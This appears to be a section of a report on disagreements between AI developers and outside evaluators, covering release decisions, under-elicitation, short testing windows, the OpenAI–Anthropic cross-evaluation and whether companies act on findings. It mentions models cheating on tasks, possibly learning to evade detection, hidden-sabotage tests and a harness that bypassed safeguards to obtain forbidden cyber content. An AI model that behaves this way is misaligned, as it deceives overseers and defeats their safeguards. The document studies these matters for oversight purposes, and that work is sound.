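OpenAI's safety overview describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol". Its system card reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Both claims compare Astra only with Sol, so an auditor could still ask whether Astra's behaviour is acceptable.

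OpenAI uses an absolute standard for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, without detailed human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

Even a large relative improvement can be ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A developer will naturally see fewer flags as progress. Nobody can tell from the count alone which interpretation is right, and METR thinks finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

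Both rules do harm when they lead to the wrong decision. If the developer releases B and it is worse, people receive more unsafe answers until somebody notices, and some of the harm may be permanent. If B is fine but the developer holds it back, users wait longer for its improvements, the developer pays for more tests, and A stays in use with any faults that B would have corrected.

A simple formula shows how these costs affect the decision. Let *H* be the cost of releasing an unacceptable version, *D* the cost of holding back an acceptable one, and *p* the probability that B is unacceptable. Releasing B has the lower expected cost if *pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which means

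*p* < *D*/(*D* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the developer should release B when it is more likely than not to be acceptable. If a wrong release is 19 times as harmful, the developer should release B only if *p*, the probability that it is unacceptable, is below 5%. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the formula shows why "no regression shown" may be enough for a formatting change that engineers can reverse in an hour, and far too little for a change to how the model advises people in distress. The developer also bears much of *D*, the harm from wrongly holding B back, while its users bear much of *H*, the harm from wrongly releasing it, so the developer should not be the only one weighing them.

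Developers and auditors can avoid most of this argument by agreeing before the test what they will do if the result is inconclusive. They might agree to keep the current model if the test concerns severe harms, and to release the new one to a small group of users if it concerns minor harms. They should also agree who will pay to test more prompts.

### When a low score is weak evidence

Fairly passing a difficult test shows that a model has the skill. A model that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may not have given it the right prompts, the right tools or enough time. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. A quick test reveals the skill in 40% of the models that have it, a thorough one in 90%, and neither gives false alarms. If the model fails the quick test, the chance that it has the skill is still 38%. If it fails the thorough test,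 the chance is 9%.

METR called its April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 preliminary. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it did the work "in a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps. METR expected the model to score higher with more effort to elicit its abilities.

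Outside evaluators were still short of time in 2026. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give the biology evaluator SecureBio five working days with Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, but then received only four days. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

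When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on its simulated cyberattack tasks from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. Stopping at 10 million would have underestimated what the models could do, and even the higher score is only a lower bound on their ability. OpenAI cites this result in its playbook and calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure".

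A developer can fairly object that an auditor could always ask for more time. Too large a testing budget can also exaggerate a danger, because most attackers could not match it. OpenAI recommends matching the effort to the claim. If the claim is that safeguards withstand experts, testers should use the strongest attack that experts could realistically mount. The AI Security Institute did this with GPT-5.5. It built a custom harness that applied the same method for bypassing the safeguards to one malicious request after another, and obtained forbidden cyber content across the requests OpenAI had supplied.

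A developer and an auditor may accept the same score but disagree about whether it is low. If an attack succeeds once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $20, the developer can report a 5% success rate, while the auditor can report a cost of $400 per successful attack. OpenAI suggests that reports consider both the success rate and the expected cost of a success.

Developers also have mixed incentives for strong elicitation. It produces impressive scores on a public benchmark, but on a test of dangerous capabilities, a high score may oblige the developer to add safeguards. An auditor should therefore check that the harness for the dangerous-capability tests is at least as good as the one used for the advertised scores. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, which would make this check easier.

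The most useful evidence in these disputes is a series of scores at increasing budgets. If the score levels off well below the agreed threshold, the developer has a reasonable case, though a new method could still raise the score. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, neither side knows the model's limit, and the report should say so.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

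In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day. Each company relaxed some of its external filters for the other's tests. Neither aimed for an exact comparison, and both explained in their reports why the tests could not provide one.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. The researchers were more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially their willingness to help with misuse. But in many of the tests, Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in text-only software that it had built for Claude. The models had to write tool requests as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated mechanism, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors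 with tools in about 6% of all transcripts.

Anthropic's software also failed to preserve the models' private reasoning between turns, the same problem that OpenAI later found in the ARC-AGI-3 harness. In a test of hidden sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that gap to how well each model could work in this software. The figures are therefore weak evidence of which company's models would be better at sabotage in normal use.

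The tests in OpenAI (2025) had other limits. In one, OpenAI replayed conversations in which human testers had found weaknesses in its own models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well, but they may have had other weaknesses that these conversations would not reveal. In a jailbreak test, the two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that the automatic grader caused most of the gap. The grader tended to mark polite refusals and redirections as failures, and did so more often with Claude.

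Even perfect grading would have left room for disagreement about the results. In tests of how often models invent facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and invented more. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that Claude recognised its own uncertainty, but thought there were too many for the model to be useful. Claude's caution might suit a hospital better than someone writing a quiz.

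The companies could also disagree about what counts as unsafe. One test question was which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism in the past. Opus 4 listed discriminatory laws, propaganda and economic exploitation, and explained that understanding them helps people resist such ideas. OpenAI counted this as a successful jailbreak because the question was a disguised request for advice, though a history teacher might have considered it a good answer.

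The two companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. In a fairer repeat, each developer would supply the software for its own models, and a third party would choose new prompts and mark all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Because such closely coordinated exercises take so much organising, Bowman and colleagues expect them to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They suggest that publishing test materials may help more outside evaluators.

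### Whether companies act on the findings

Auditors may also complain that nothing happened after they reported a fault, while the developer insists it took the finding seriously. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, looked for public evidence. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

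Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and attributed to the finding. The researchers documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

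The study counts a company that repaired a fault quietly the same as one that did nothing, so it does not show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. A developer may have good reasons for silence, for instance if describing a repair would help attackers or if its own staff had already found the fault. The researchers also had to judge which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate. Stephen Casper, one of the study's authors, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calling for stronger outside evaluation.

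The result is still a fair criticism, because the public cannot check an undisclosed repair. Even when a developer discloses a repair, outsiders may not have verified it, as with OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring system. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport. A developer could start by publishing a numbered list of findings, with its response to each and the date an outsider retested the system. It could withhold technical details until the repair was complete.

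### Putting disagreements on record

The parties should set the scoring rules in advance, including how they will treat cheating, refusals and unfinished answers. Doing so did not make METR's measurement of Sol reliable, but it let readers know which figure followed METR's standard method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting what tests of chemical and biological risks measure, how evaluators carry them out and how the results affect decisions. A developer that followed it would leave less room for argument about what it had done.

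No plan covers every case, so the report should give the result under each disputed rule, as METR and ARC Prize did. Readers can then see whether the choice of rule changes the decision. If it does, the developer and auditor can review the disputed answers together or rerun the test.

Suppose that the auditor has now tested A and B on 6,000 new prompts each. The parties disagree about answers that give correct advice but leave out when to seek urgent help. Their record might look like this:

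| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Disputed answers | 80 from B and 14 from A |
| Rule in the test plan | None; the plan did not mention omissions |
| Developer's rule | These answers are safe. B is 0.5 points below A (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.1 above), so it passes the 2-point margin |
| Auditor's rule | These answers are unsafe. B is 1.6 points below A (interval from 2.3 to 0.9 below), so it does not pass |
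| Joint check | Two doctors, one chosen by each party, mark the 94 answers without knowing which version wrote them |
| Result of the check | The doctors agree that 61 of B's answers and 9 of A's are unsafe. B is 1.4 points below A (interval from 2.1 to 0.7 below) and does not pass |
| Decision | A stays in use while the developer repairs B |
| Dissent | The developer thinks the doctors applied too strict a standard; the report prints its statement in full |

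Later corrections belong in the record too, and a short dated note would be enough. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures on Astra's launch page after publishing it. The published rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

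Some disagreements will remain even after tests are rerun, and the public should be able to read both sides. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to allow this, but it needs to be a contractual right. When METR tested Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
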